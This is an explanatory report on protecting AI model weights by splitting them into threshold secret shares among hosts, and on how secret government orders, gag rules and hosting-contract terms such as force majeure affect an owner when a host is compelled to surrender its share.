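# What a contract can do when a government secretly compels a host of AI model weights

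## Weight shares, their hosts, and why compulsion differs from collusion

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, describes them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". It summarizes a report that Irregular's chief executive wrote with the research institute RAND. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who copies the complete set can run the model on other hardware, without its safeguards or the permission of the company that developed it (the owner).

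Owners often run their models on other companies' machines. CoreWeave (2025), which rents out computing hardware, announced a contract worth up to $11.9 billion to supply OpenAI with capacity for training and delivering its latest models. If one host holds a whole model, a theft, a dishonest employee or a court order there can expose all of it. Security that withstands the most capable states could take many years to build, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An owner might therefore split the weights into shares and give each share to a different host, so that no host can read the model alone.

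A government can lawfully order a host to hand over its share, and can add a gag order that forbids the host from revealing the demand. This report is about what the contract between owner and host can still do for the owner in that situation. There is no public case of a government compelling a host to surrender a weight share, so the evidence comes from cloud, telephone and email providers that received secret demands for other kinds of data.

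### How threshold secret sharing works

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method for dividing a secret into n pieces in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The secret is easy to compute from any k pieces, where k is the threshold, but k − 1 pieces leave every possible value equally likely.

A threshold of 2 works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. The owner chooses a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, then gives each host one point on it. (For a higher threshold k, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1.) The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of hosts, so only the remainder after division by that prime is kept.

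Take the secret 7, the prime 11, three hosts and a threshold of 2. The owner draws the slope 3, so the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x. The shares are:

- host 1: f(1) = 10
- host 2: f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- host 3: f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Any two hosts can now recover the secret, 7. From host 1 to host 2, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and going back one step from host 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7. Hosts 2 and 3 get the slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from host 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. From host 1 to host 3, the value changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, over two steps. The slope is again 3, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.

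Host 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 7, the slope would be 3, and if it were 10, the slope would be 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one of the eleven possible slopes, and the owner was equally likely to choose any of them. Host 1 has learned nothing about the secret, and no amount of computing power changes that. This depends on using remainders, because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, host 1 could at least conclude that the secret is below 10.

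To share a model, the owner converts every weight to a whole number and applies the procedure to each one separately, with fresh randomness. A share is about as large as the data it protects, so each of three hosts stores roughly a full model's worth of numbers, which are meaningless on their own. The owner can also replace all the shares without changing the secret (share refresh), after which old shares can't be combined with new ones to recover it.

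The threshold also determines how many hosts a government has to compel. Under a 2-of-3 split it needs two, and the owner can lose any one share without losing the model. Under a 3-of-3 split it needs all three, but if one host fails or refuses, the other two shares are useless. Shamir noted the same problem in groups where every member has a veto.

### The non-collusion assumption and how it fails

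All of this depends on what cryptographers call the non-collusion assumption, that hosts with enough shares to reach the threshold never combine them. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on computation split between two servers, treats the assumption as inherent to such designs. If the assumption fails, the mathematics provides no further protection.

Splitting model weights into shares held by separate hosts can fail to protect them if the hosts conspire for gain, for instance to sell the model. It can also fail if an attacker breaks into enough hosts and takes the shares without their consent, or if a binding legal order requires hosts to hand their shares to a government, which is compelled disclosure. The owner loses the same thing in each case, but the remedies differ a good deal.

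The cryptographic literature mostly considers conspiracy among hosts. *P²RAG* (2026) repeats the reasons Microsoft researchers gave in 2011 for trusting hosts not to collude: collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or contrary to the hosts' competing business interests. It treats breaches separately because attackers who break into different systems may have no chance to coordinate. *Cryptε* (2019), a design for private data analysis, suggests that "strict legal bindings" could impose non-collusion and that the hosts could swear affidavits about following the protocol.

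*MORSE* (2024) explains the mechanism with two rival cloud companies that each hold a share. If one shows its share to the other, it also gives its rival proof of a data leak. The rival can then invoke privacy law against it and take its customers. Both companies can foresee this, so neither offers to show its share.

That argument breaks down almost completely under compulsion, though it is sensible for conspirators. A penalty works by changing a choice, and a host considering a bribe has one. A host that suffers a break-in did not choose the disclosure, though the prospect of liability may have persuaded it to spend more on security beforehand. A compelled host does have a choice of sorts, but the state punishes disobedience, so a contractual penalty only sets one sanction against another. The law also requires the leak here, whereas in the *MORSE* scenario it punishes the leak. The share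 goes to an authority and the gag order keeps the host quiet, so no rival ends up holding the proof and nobody with a reason to complain learns of the disclosure.

### One government, several hosts

Splitting a secret helps most when the hosts fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three hosts independently has a 5% chance per year of exposing its share. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.7%, so a 2-of-3 split cuts the owner's risk to roughly a seventh of what it would be with a single host. But if all three hosts are subject to one government, and there is a 5% chance per year that this government decides it wants the model, it will serve as many orders as the threshold requires. The owner's risk is then 5%, the same as with a single host.

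Engineers face this problem with hardware. A flaw in one type of protected processor affects every machine that uses it, as *Pirateship* (2026) points out, yet standard failure models treat each machine as independent. *Pirateship* instead counts failures by platform, meaning machines that share hardware, an operator or a location. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) is similarly strict about servers in one cloud data centre, where a single malicious employee could see both parties' memory. The owner of a split model should likewise count the governments that can legally command its hosts, as well as the hosts themselves.

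If all three hosts in a 2-of-3 split are in one country, the government there needs two orders under the same body of law, and it can pick the two hosts that seem least likely to object. With one host in each of three countries, each government can reach only one share, which reveals nothing. To obtain another, it must get help from a second government or find leverage over a foreign host. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020), which proposes spreading personal data over several data centres, suggests that lawful access would then presumably have to satisfy the laws of every country involved. For a 2-of-3 split, two countries would be enough, and allied governments may be willing to cooperate.

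A server's location is also a poor guide to which government can compel the company running it. In the deployment behind Divvi Up's *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, a system for gathering statistics from phones' Covid-19 exposure alerts, engineers placed the two servers on Amazon's and Google's clouds so that no single organisation controlled both. This protects against a rogue operator, but much less against the United States government, because both companies are American.

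### How far the technique has come

Placing the hosts in three countries best resists a single government, but it also makes the cryptography perform worst, because hosts running a model on shares must exchange messages throughout the computation. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) note in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that interactive protocols of this kind work well on a fast local network but degrade severely over slow, long-distance links.

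Even side by side, the hosts would be far too slow for a leading model. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems that run language models or similar networks under cryptographic protection. The largest model under conventional protection had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and the record has not moved since, while public models have passed a trillion. From published measurements they projected the cost of generating one token, which is a word or part of a word:

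| Model size | Time per token, three-party secret sharing | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters (measured) | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| 70 billion (projected) | about 27 minutes | about 21 GB |
| 405 billion (projected) | about 2.6 hours | about 119 GB |

These figures assume a local network of 20 gigabits per second. An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds per token. The fastest protocol family in the comparison would need about two minutes per token at that size, and an outside dealer would first have to deliver about 1.4 terabytes of key material.

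Zhou, Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *From Models to Services* (2026). They surveyed eight cryptographic inference protocols, none of which had been tested on a production service and only two of which had been tested on models with at least 7 billion parameters. All eight are designed to protect against the model's provider, whereas an owner who splits weights among hosts is the party that needs protection.

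Secret sharing is already used outside the laboratory. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* describes services that compute sums and counts from software usage data without exposing any individual record, and it lists subpoenas alongside breaches as a concern for anyone who stores such data. For model weights, secure enclaves have been more common in practice. These are areas of a processor that keep their contents encrypted even from the machine's operator. Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used one in a trial described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), keeping the weights hidden from the evaluators and the test questions hidden from Anthropic. *Unextractable Protocol Models* presents a method related to secret sharing that distributes parts of a model among participants and keeps altering them so that parts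 from different moments do not fit together. The paper tested it on models of about half a billion and one billion parameters.

Neither review includes a frontier model that runs on secret shares. Storage is a more plausible near-term use, because a host that only keeps a share of a backup copy doesn't compute or exchange messages, which removes most of this overhead. A government could still demand the host's share.

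### Why a government might go to the host

An owner will normally keep a complete copy of its own weights, and the obvious move for a government would be to demand that copy. But sometimes the owner is abroad and the government can reach only the hosts. It may also sometimes prefer to avoid the owner, because owners fight such demands.

Events in June 2026 give some idea of what an owner can do once it knows of a government demand, although that demand concerned access to models and not the surrender of weights. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic obeyed but publicly called the rationale wrong (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). It disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends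 top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Over the following weekend it sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order (Fortune, 2026).

A secret order to a host removes that opportunity. The owner cannot dispute a demand it has not heard of, and it has no particular reason to refresh the shares. The host has less at stake because it does not own the model, and it may well have government business to protect. The government still needs power over enough hosts to reach the threshold. If it has power over only one, it can keep that host's share and wait for another, provided the owner does not refresh the shares in the meantime.

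### The parts of a hosting contract that matter

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, under which OpenAI rents machines, is a useful example. It was signed in May 2025 and is governed by New York law. It covers ordinary hosting and not weight shares, but it has the terms an owner of shares would have to rely on.

- Confidentiality: CoreWeave may not disclose the data that OpenAI keeps on its machines, except where the law, a subpoena or a law enforcement demand requires it.
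- Force majeure: neither company is liable for failures that result from outside events such as "government actions or restrictions", although this excuse does not extend to payment obligations.
- Notice: a company facing a compelled disclosure must make commercially reasonable efforts to warn the other, "to the extent legally permitted".
- Termination: either company may end the agreement over a material breach that the other fails to cure, and OpenAI may also cancel an affected order once a force majeure event has lasted thirty days.
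- Deletion: CoreWeave must follow a policy of retaining none of OpenAI's data, "subject to applicable law".

The confidentiality, notice and deletion terms all make exceptions where the law requires them, and the force majeure clause can excuse a host when a government prevents it from performing. The right to terminate has no such exception, but OpenAI could terminate over a secret disclosure only after learning of it.

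## Which secret orders could reach a weight share

Lawmakers wrote most secret disclosure powers with emails, phone records and wiretaps in mind. Whether such a power reaches a weight share depends on its wording, and no court has publicly ruled on the question. The owner also needs to know who can issue the order, how long the host must stay silent, and whether anyone can challenge the order while the owner is unaware of it.

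### American warrants and subpoenas for stored data

American investigators usually obtain customers' data from cloud companies under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Its main power, in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, lets a government body demand the contents of communications that a "remote computing service" holds for a customer. The customer must have sent the data electronically, or the service must have created it by processing such data. The service must also hold the data solely to provide storage or processing. Another section of the U.S. Code defines a remote computing service as one provided "to the public".

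Federal law treats nearly any transfer of data by wire or radio as an electronic communication, so a share that an owner uploads to a commercial cloud company probably counts as one, though a share delivered on a hard drive might not. A host that works only for a few chosen partners also may not count as serving the public.

The owner would gain little if the host fell outside the Act. The host would still have to obey ordinary search warrants and grand jury subpoenas, and the Act's limits on what the government can demand would no longer apply. However, the government could not use the Act's gag provision, and the federal rule on grand jury secrecy does not require a company that receives a subpoena to keep it secret.

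Inside the Act, investigators can use three instruments:

- A judge can issue a warrant on probable cause, and nobody has to notify the customer.
- Investigators can serve a subpoena, but must notify the customer first unless they obtain a delay.
- A judge can issue a lesser court order if "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable grounds to think the data relevant and material to a criminal investigation. The customer is again entitled to notice, subject to delay.

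In practice, large providers have insisted on a warrant before disclosing contents since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects stored email. A warrant requires a link to a crime, so a government that only wanted to run or study somebody else's model would have no basis for one. But a prosecutor investigating trade-secret theft or an export offence could argue that the weights are evidence.

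The CLOUD Act, a 2018 amendment, extends the host's duty to data it controls on servers abroad, but gives the host a limited defence when the customer is foreign. The host has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or modify the demand if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure could break the law of a country with a data-access agreement, such as Britain or Australia. While the motion is pending, the host must normally preserve the data but need not produce it. Even under a gag, the host may tell the designated authority in the customer's country that the demand exists, so the British government could learn of an order before a British owner does.

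### The gag under section 2705(b)

The gag comes from section 2705(b) of the same title of the U.S. Code. A court must grant it if there is reason to believe that notice will result in danger to someone's safety, flight from prosecution, evidence destruction or tampering, witness intimidation, other serious jeopardy to an investigation, or undue delay of a trial. The gag bars the host from telling any other person, including the owner's other hosts.

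Share refresh gives prosecutors a ready argument for secrecy, because an owner who hears that the government has taken one share can make it useless by refreshing. A prosecutor could call this tampering with evidence, even though the owner would call it routine security. The more effective the refresh, the stronger the prosecutor's argument.

The gag on a warrant lasts "for such period as the court deems appropriate", with no maximum. For a subpoena or the lesser court order, the government can obtain a gag only to the extent that it may delay its own notice to the customer. It can delay that notice for up to 90 days at a time, with extensions. According to a floor speech in the Congressional Record (2026), Justice Department policy caps gags at three years, but the department can rescind or ignore that policy at will.

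Gags are common, although the best public figures are several years old. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice-president, told the House Judiciary Committee in June 2021 that Microsoft received 2,400 to 3,500 federal secrecy orders a year, accompanying a quarter to a third of the legal demands it received. In a 2016 lawsuit, Microsoft had counted 2,576 secrecy orders over 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. The 2026 floor speech asserted, without giving a count, that the number of gagged demands had only grown in the previous four years. Some gags last until it is too late for any practical response. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Digital Sneak and Peek* (2026) describes a 2018 subpoena to Apple for the data of two Democratic members of Congress. Gags kept the subpoena secret until 2021.

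These figures mostly concern ordinary account holders. For business customers, Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to go to the company rather than its cloud provider, unless that would compromise the investigation. An owner that is only a witness should therefore often hear of a demand directly, though an owner that is a suspect probably won't.

### What courts have done about these gags

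Providers can contest a gag order, but they may have to hand over the data before a court rules on the challenge. In January 2023 prosecutors obtained a warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account and an order forbidding Twitter to reveal the warrant. Twitter asked to have its objection to the gag settled before it handed anything over. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2023), rejected that argument and upheld the gag. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal and gave no reasons, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court denies X appeal challenging constitutionality of nondisclosure order* (2024). A host that made the same challenge could have to hand over its weight share even if it later won the right to speak about the order.

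Twitter, by then renamed X, did better against a blanket gag in the D.C. Circuit's *In re Sealed Case* (2025). In December 2023, prosecutors had asked a magistrate judge for permission to bar companies from disclosing any subpoena for user records issued in one investigation over the following year. They had no particular subpoena to show the judge, who agreed and left them to decide each time whether disclosure would cause harm. In January 2024, they served X with a subpoena for records on two users and attached the gag.

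The D.C. Circuit held that this violated section 2705(b), because the statute requires the court itself to find reason to believe that disclosure will cause harm. The magistrate judge gave two lines of reasoning, but such a finding would have had to cover subpoenas issued many months later, when the investigation might already be public or the suspect in custody. It would also have had to cover any account with any provider, including accounts of people peripheral to the case.

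The ruling would help the hosts of a split model only a little. The judges called it narrow and left open whether a better-defined order covering future subpoenas could be lawful. They also saw no inherent problem with a single gag on several existing subpoenas, and X conceded that such a gag could be lawful. A prosecutor who already knows the three hosts of a 2-of-3 split can therefore put all three demands before a judge and ask for one gag. The court did strike down the blanket order, which is most useful to a prosecutor who is still looking for the hosts.

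The ruling also came too late to help the people whose records were at stake. The gag ended after about six months, while the appeal was pending, and the court ruled roughly a year after that. It decided the otherwise moot case only because X was likely to face similar orders again.

Owners who learn of a gag afterwards may have trouble finding out why a court imposed it. In February the D.C. Circuit (2026) largely refused a request by Empower Oversight, a nonprofit, to unseal the government's applications for gags connected with a 2017 grand jury subpoena. It sent one limited question back to the lower court, about a later report by the Justice Department's inspector general. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* concludes that the best chance to challenge secrecy is when a court issues the order. For a split model, only the host can bring a challenge at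 that point.

Congress may shorten these gags. On August 31, 2026, the House passed the NDO Fairness Act (an NDO is a non-disclosure order), which would require notice after 90 days (Office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald, *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives*, 2026). No Senate vote had been reported by early December.

A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*, contains several provisions that would suit an owner of weights:

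- A gag would last at most 90 days (a year in cases of child sexual exploitation), and each extension would need fresh written findings.
- The judge would have to review the individual demand, and consider whether the host could safely tell somebody within the customer's organization, or its lawyers.
- If the host challenged the gag, its duty to disclose would normally pause until the court decided, which is what Twitter failed to obtain in 2023.
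- After the gag expired, the government would have to send the customer a copy of the demand within five business days.

Ninety days is still a long time for a government to hold a share without the owner knowing. Refreshing the shares every month would limit the damage whether or not the bill passes.

### National security letters

An FBI official can issue a national security letter without asking a judge. The version for communications companies covers a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. It doesn't cover contents, so the FBI can't lawfully use it to obtain a share. But if the FBI knows that a company stores data for an AI developer, a letter could help confirm who pays for the account and how long it has existed. This information is useful to a government that has to find enough hosts to reach the threshold.

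The gag also takes effect without a judge's approval, once a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations, or endanger someone's life or safety. The recipient may still tell its lawyers and anyone whose help it needs to comply. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York found the original rules for reviewing these gags unconstitutional because they left the recipient to start a lawsuit and made the judge defer heavily to the government. The court suggested a procedure called reciprocal notice, in which the recipient tells the government that it objects and the government must then go to court to justify the gag.

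Congress wrote reciprocal notice into law in 2015, giving the government 30 days to apply to a court after a recipient objects to a gag. The recipient can object with a short letter, which shifts the work of litigation to the government. A hosting contract could reasonably require the host to send that letter. The FBI must also reconsider each gag when the investigation closes and three years after it began, although it may keep the gag in place.

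### Foreign intelligence orders

The government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) without a criminal investigation. A special court hears its applications in secret. For a traditional order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the place the government wants to monitor (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

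FISA's rules on physical searches fit a share stored on a server better than its rules on electronic surveillance, which suit live communications. Both sets of rules let the court order a "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to help in a way that protects secrecy. A company that stores a share is plainly a custodian, and the secrecy has no fixed end.

The owner's best protection is the requirement that the target be a foreign power or an agent of one. Being foreign does not make an AI company a foreign power, but it could count as one if a foreign government directs and controls it. An American owner would be harder to target. According to *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), the definition of an agent is much broader for foreigners than for Americans, who must be potentially involved in certain crimes, such as espionage.

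#### Section 702 and the 2024 change to who can be compelled

Congress added section 702 in 2008 to avoid these individual orders. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. The FISA court approves the certification and its procedures for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets. The government can then target any foreigner it reasonably believes to be abroad and direct American companies to help. Goitein puts the number of targets in 2024 at 291,824. FISA's definition of a person includes corporations, so a foreign AI developer could in principle be a target.

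It is less clear whether section 702 reaches a stored share. The government usually gives a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company hands over communications to or from it. A share is a file that its owner put in storage and may never have sent to another person. But a directive can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance" needed for a collection, and the law covers stored communications as well as live ones. The government would probably argue that uploading the share was itself a communication.

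The range of companies that must comply has grown. The original definition of an "electronic communication service provider" covered telephone and internet companies, cloud services and other communications companies with access to users' messages. A company that received a directive argued that it was none of these, and the FISA court and its appeals court agreed. The published rulings omit the company's name, but The New York Times reported in April 2024 that it was a data centre for cloud computing.

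That month Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempted only a few categories, such as homes, hotels and restaurants. A data centre fits the new wording even if it only rents out space and power. So would a host that serves only a few selected owners, which might escape the Stored Communications Act. The Justice Department told senators that it would apply the change only to the type of company in the court case, but that promise is not in the statute. A company of that type could also well be hosting a share.

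#### What the lapse of section 702 changes

Section 702 has since expired. The House failed to pass a short-term extension on June 11, 2026, before its recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). A sunset clause repealed the section the next day. Existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire, the last of them on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

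A host can't simply ignore a directive in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service says companies can still challenge directives in the FISA court, and the government can still ask that court to enforce them. In 2008, the court enforced a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law, even though that law had already expired.

In late 2026, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to pass a renewal before the newly elected Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed any renewal without major reforms. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter in which Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders not to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. No renewal had been reported by early December.

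If Congress does nothing, the government will have to return to traditional orders in March 2027. This would matter a great deal for a foreign owner with no ties to its government, because the FISA court would again have to approve each target. It would matter less for the host, because traditional orders already reach custodians and could still reach data centres after the 2024 definition lapsed.

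### The All Writs Act and the Defense Production Act

Two older American laws give broad powers that have little to do with communications. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets a federal court issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support its existing jurisdiction. Prosecutors would mainly use it when they already had a warrant, for instance to make a host find the right file or export it in a readable form. The Act has no gag provision, but a court can seal its order, and prosecutors have asked courts to use the Act to gag companies that section 2705(b) does not cover.

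The host could resist by arguing that the order is too burdensome or goes beyond what Congress intended. Apple made these arguments in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI wanted its help to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, saying the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Copying a stored file is much easier than writing new software to defeat a phone's security, so a host would have a weaker case than Apple.

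The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government ordinarily uses it to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes this use from broader, largely untested powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the Act's most recent extension ran through September of that year.

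A government could plausibly use this Act to claim a host's computing capacity, but it would have more trouble claiming a share. Regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a host sells storage, not its customers' files. The allocation power might still reach a share, since a share is arguably a material that the host controls, but no court has tested such a broad reading. The Act's compulsion powers also come with no general secrecy requirement, so the host could normally tell the owner, who could then go to court.

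#### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use this Act against Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A January memorandum from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, required the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said the government might use the Act to compel the company if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

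Rozenshtein considered two demands that the government might make. The first was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could say that it was asking for an existing product on new terms, while Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product. The wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government here. The second was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, which looked much more like a demand for a new product and would also raise questions about free speech.

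Anthropic refused, and the government did not carry out the threat. President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the label in court.

The dispute was about terms of use, and nobody asked a host for a copy of the weights. Anthropic knew of the demand and could contest it, as with the June order on access to its models. Rozenshtein thought the most likely response to a formal order would be to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary block, which can come within days.

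### Britain, Australia and China

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a secretary of state can issue a technical capability notice with the approval of a senior judge known as a Judicial Commissioner. The notice requires a telecommunications operator to be able to comply with later warrants, for example by removing encryption it has applied. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include companies that help customers store communications, which can consist of "data of any description". A cloud company that holds a share for customers in Britain could therefore receive a notice, even if it is based abroad.

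To obtain the share, the government needs an authorization other than the notice, such as an equipment interference warrant, which can cover communications and "any other information". A notice could make a host remove its own disk encryption so that officials can read the share, but it could not make the host rebuild the model from that one share.

Section 255(8) forbids the recipient and its staff from revealing the existence or contents of a notice without the secretary of state's permission. The ban has no end date. Equipment interference warrants have their own secrecy rules, with criminal penalties. The recipient of a notice can ask the secretary of state to review it, and the review must involve a Judicial Commissioner and a technical advisory board. The recipient can also complain to a specialist court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The public learned of the notice given to Apple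 in 2025 from press reports, not from the government or the company.

Australia has a similar system under a 2018 law, which covers a wide range of companies with users in Australia. The heads of certain police and intelligence agencies can issue technical assistance notices, which require a company to give help it is already able to give. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's agreement, can issue technical capability notices, which require a company to build a new ability. Agencies still need a warrant for data that would require one without a notice, and they can't demand a systemic weakness in a product's security. Disclosing a notice without authorization can bring up to five years in prison, even after the notice has ended. A company can seek judicial review, and can ask for an independent assessment of a capability notice before it takes effect.

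China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less specific. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work, in accordance with law, and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. The law does not mention stored data, but its wording does not exclude a weight share. It sets no time limit on secrecy and requires no court approval. Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 alone creates an enforceable duty to hand over data, but a host in China that refused could hardly rely on a court to protect it. The law allows complaints to higher authorities about abuse of power but offers no clear procedure for contesting a request.

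### The powers compared

| Power | Who issues it | Could it obtain a share? | Secrecy | How the host can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stored-data warrant | Judge | Probably, if the share is evidence of a crime | Gag for as long as the court sets | Motion to the court, but disclosure may come first |
| US stored-data subpoena or lesser court order | Prosecutor, agency or judge | Possibly, though providers usually insist on a warrant | Gag of up to 90 days, renewable | Motion to the court |
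| US national security letter | FBI | No, only customer records | Indefinite, with periodic FBI review | Objection that obliges the government to go to court |
| Traditional FISA order | FISA court | Yes, if the owner is a foreign power or its agent | No fixed end | In secret, before the FISA court |
| Section 702 directive (existing ones run until March 2027) | Attorney general and director of national intelligence | Uncertain, and only for a foreign target abroad | No fixed end | In secret, before the FISA court |
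| All Writs Act order | Federal court | Mainly in support of a warrant | None in the Act, but the court can add it | Argument about burden or lack of authority |
| Defense Production Act order | President or delegated agency | Doubtful | No general gag | Lawsuit, possibly with an urgent request to block the order |
| British technical capability notice | Secretary of state, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval | Only together with a warrant | Indefinite, unless the secretary of state permits disclosure | Review by the secretary of state, or complaint to the tribunal |
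| Australian assistance or capability notice | Agency head or attorney-general | Only together with a warrant, where the data requires one | Continues after the notice ends | Judicial review |
| Chinese intelligence request | Intelligence agency | The wording does not exclude it | No fixed end | Complaint to higher authorities |

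## When a government order excuses the host: illegality and force majeure

If a host gives its share to a government and the owner finds out and sues, the host's simplest defense is that its promise not to disclose the share never covered this disclosure. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI allows disclosures that the law requires, so a host whose contract has similar wording does not breach it by obeying a valid warrant. A host needs another excuse if its contract has no such exception, or if it did more than the exception allows.

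### Three ways out of a promise

Some promises are void from the start because keeping them would mean breaking the law, such as a host's promise to defy every government order, however lawful. Under section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a court should refuse to enforce a term if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. English courts are similarly hostile to plans to break foreign law. Ostendorf's *Foreign illegality and English courts* (2025) explains that Foster v Driscoll (1929) concerns contracts made with the intention of committing a crime abroad. A promise of defiance would therefore be of little use to the owner when an order arrived.

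An ordinary promise of confidentiality is lawful when the host makes it, and keeping it becomes unlawful only when a binding order arrives. Lawyers call this supervening illegality. Section 261 of the Restatement releases a party from a duty if an event makes performance impracticable through no fault of that party, and the contract assumed the event would not happen. Under section 264, an order from a domestic or foreign government counts as such an event.

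The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, has a parallel rule for sellers of goods in section 2-615. New York's version protects a seller who complies in good faith with a government order "whether or not it later proves to be invalid" (*Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, New York State Senate). The textbook chapter *Excuses for Nonperformance* notes a similar rule for leases. Storing a share is a service, so a court would probably start from the Restatement and use the Code as a guide.

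Frustration, the main English doctrine, ends the contract and cannot merely pause it, as Ostendorf points out. Ending the contract suits hosting badly, because a host that has copied a share for the police can usually go on storing it. But English law can also suspend a single duty. In *Celestial v UniCredit* (2024), a Court of Appeal case about sanctions, both sides accepted that if British sanctions covered a bank's payments, its duty to pay was suspended until the British licensing process was complete.

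A force majeure clause excuses a party by agreement, so the parties choose which events count, what the affected party must do first, and when either side can end the contract. CoreWeave's clause covers government actions in general terms. An owner can negotiate narrower wording, such as limiting the clause to binding written orders, but has much less influence over the general law.

### When pressure counts as an order

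Officials sometimes pressure a company without a court order. *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, a 1976 federal appeals decision from the Fifth Circuit, concerned contracts for 99 passenger jets. Ninety arrived late, by an average of 80 days, and the airline won a judgment of about $24.5 million at trial. The manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War. The published rules gave civilian and military aircraft equal priority, but officials had informally asked the industry to build military orders first and warned that resistance would bring a formal directive under the Defense Production Act. The trial judge had let the jury consider only formal written orders.

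The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. It held that "fundamentally coercive acts of Government, whatever their form" could excuse a breach, and that the contracts' wording, which included "any act of government", covered the informal policy. It relied partly on cases from the First World War. In one, a manufacturer had received an order as soon as officials told it, even orally, that it could not decline. In another, the Supreme Court excused a shipowner whose vessel had turned back a day before war began.

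The airline argued that the manufacturer could have resisted because the government was breaking its own regulations. The court thought resistance would have been futile, since the officials behind the policy could remove the industry's priority rating or issue a binding directive themselves.

This rule is generous to hosts, but it does not excuse complying with every official request. The officials in *Eastern* could turn a request into an order on their own authority, whereas an investigator who wants a stored share normally needs a judge to approve a warrant. The policy in *Eastern* was also public, and the court treated the whole industry's acceptance of it as evidence of good faith, but a host that receives a secret request has no such evidence.

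### Fault, foreseeability and the extent of the excuse

An order does not excuse a host that was already in breach. In the High Court's *Litasco S.A. v Banque El Amana S.A* (2025), a Mauritanian bank owed $1.8 million to Litasco, an oil trader based in Switzerland, under a letter of credit. The bank did not pay when the money fell due in January 2022, and later relied on orders from Mauritanian courts, the first dated April 2024. The judge held that these orders did not excuse the bank, because it could lawfully have paid at any time in the preceding two years.

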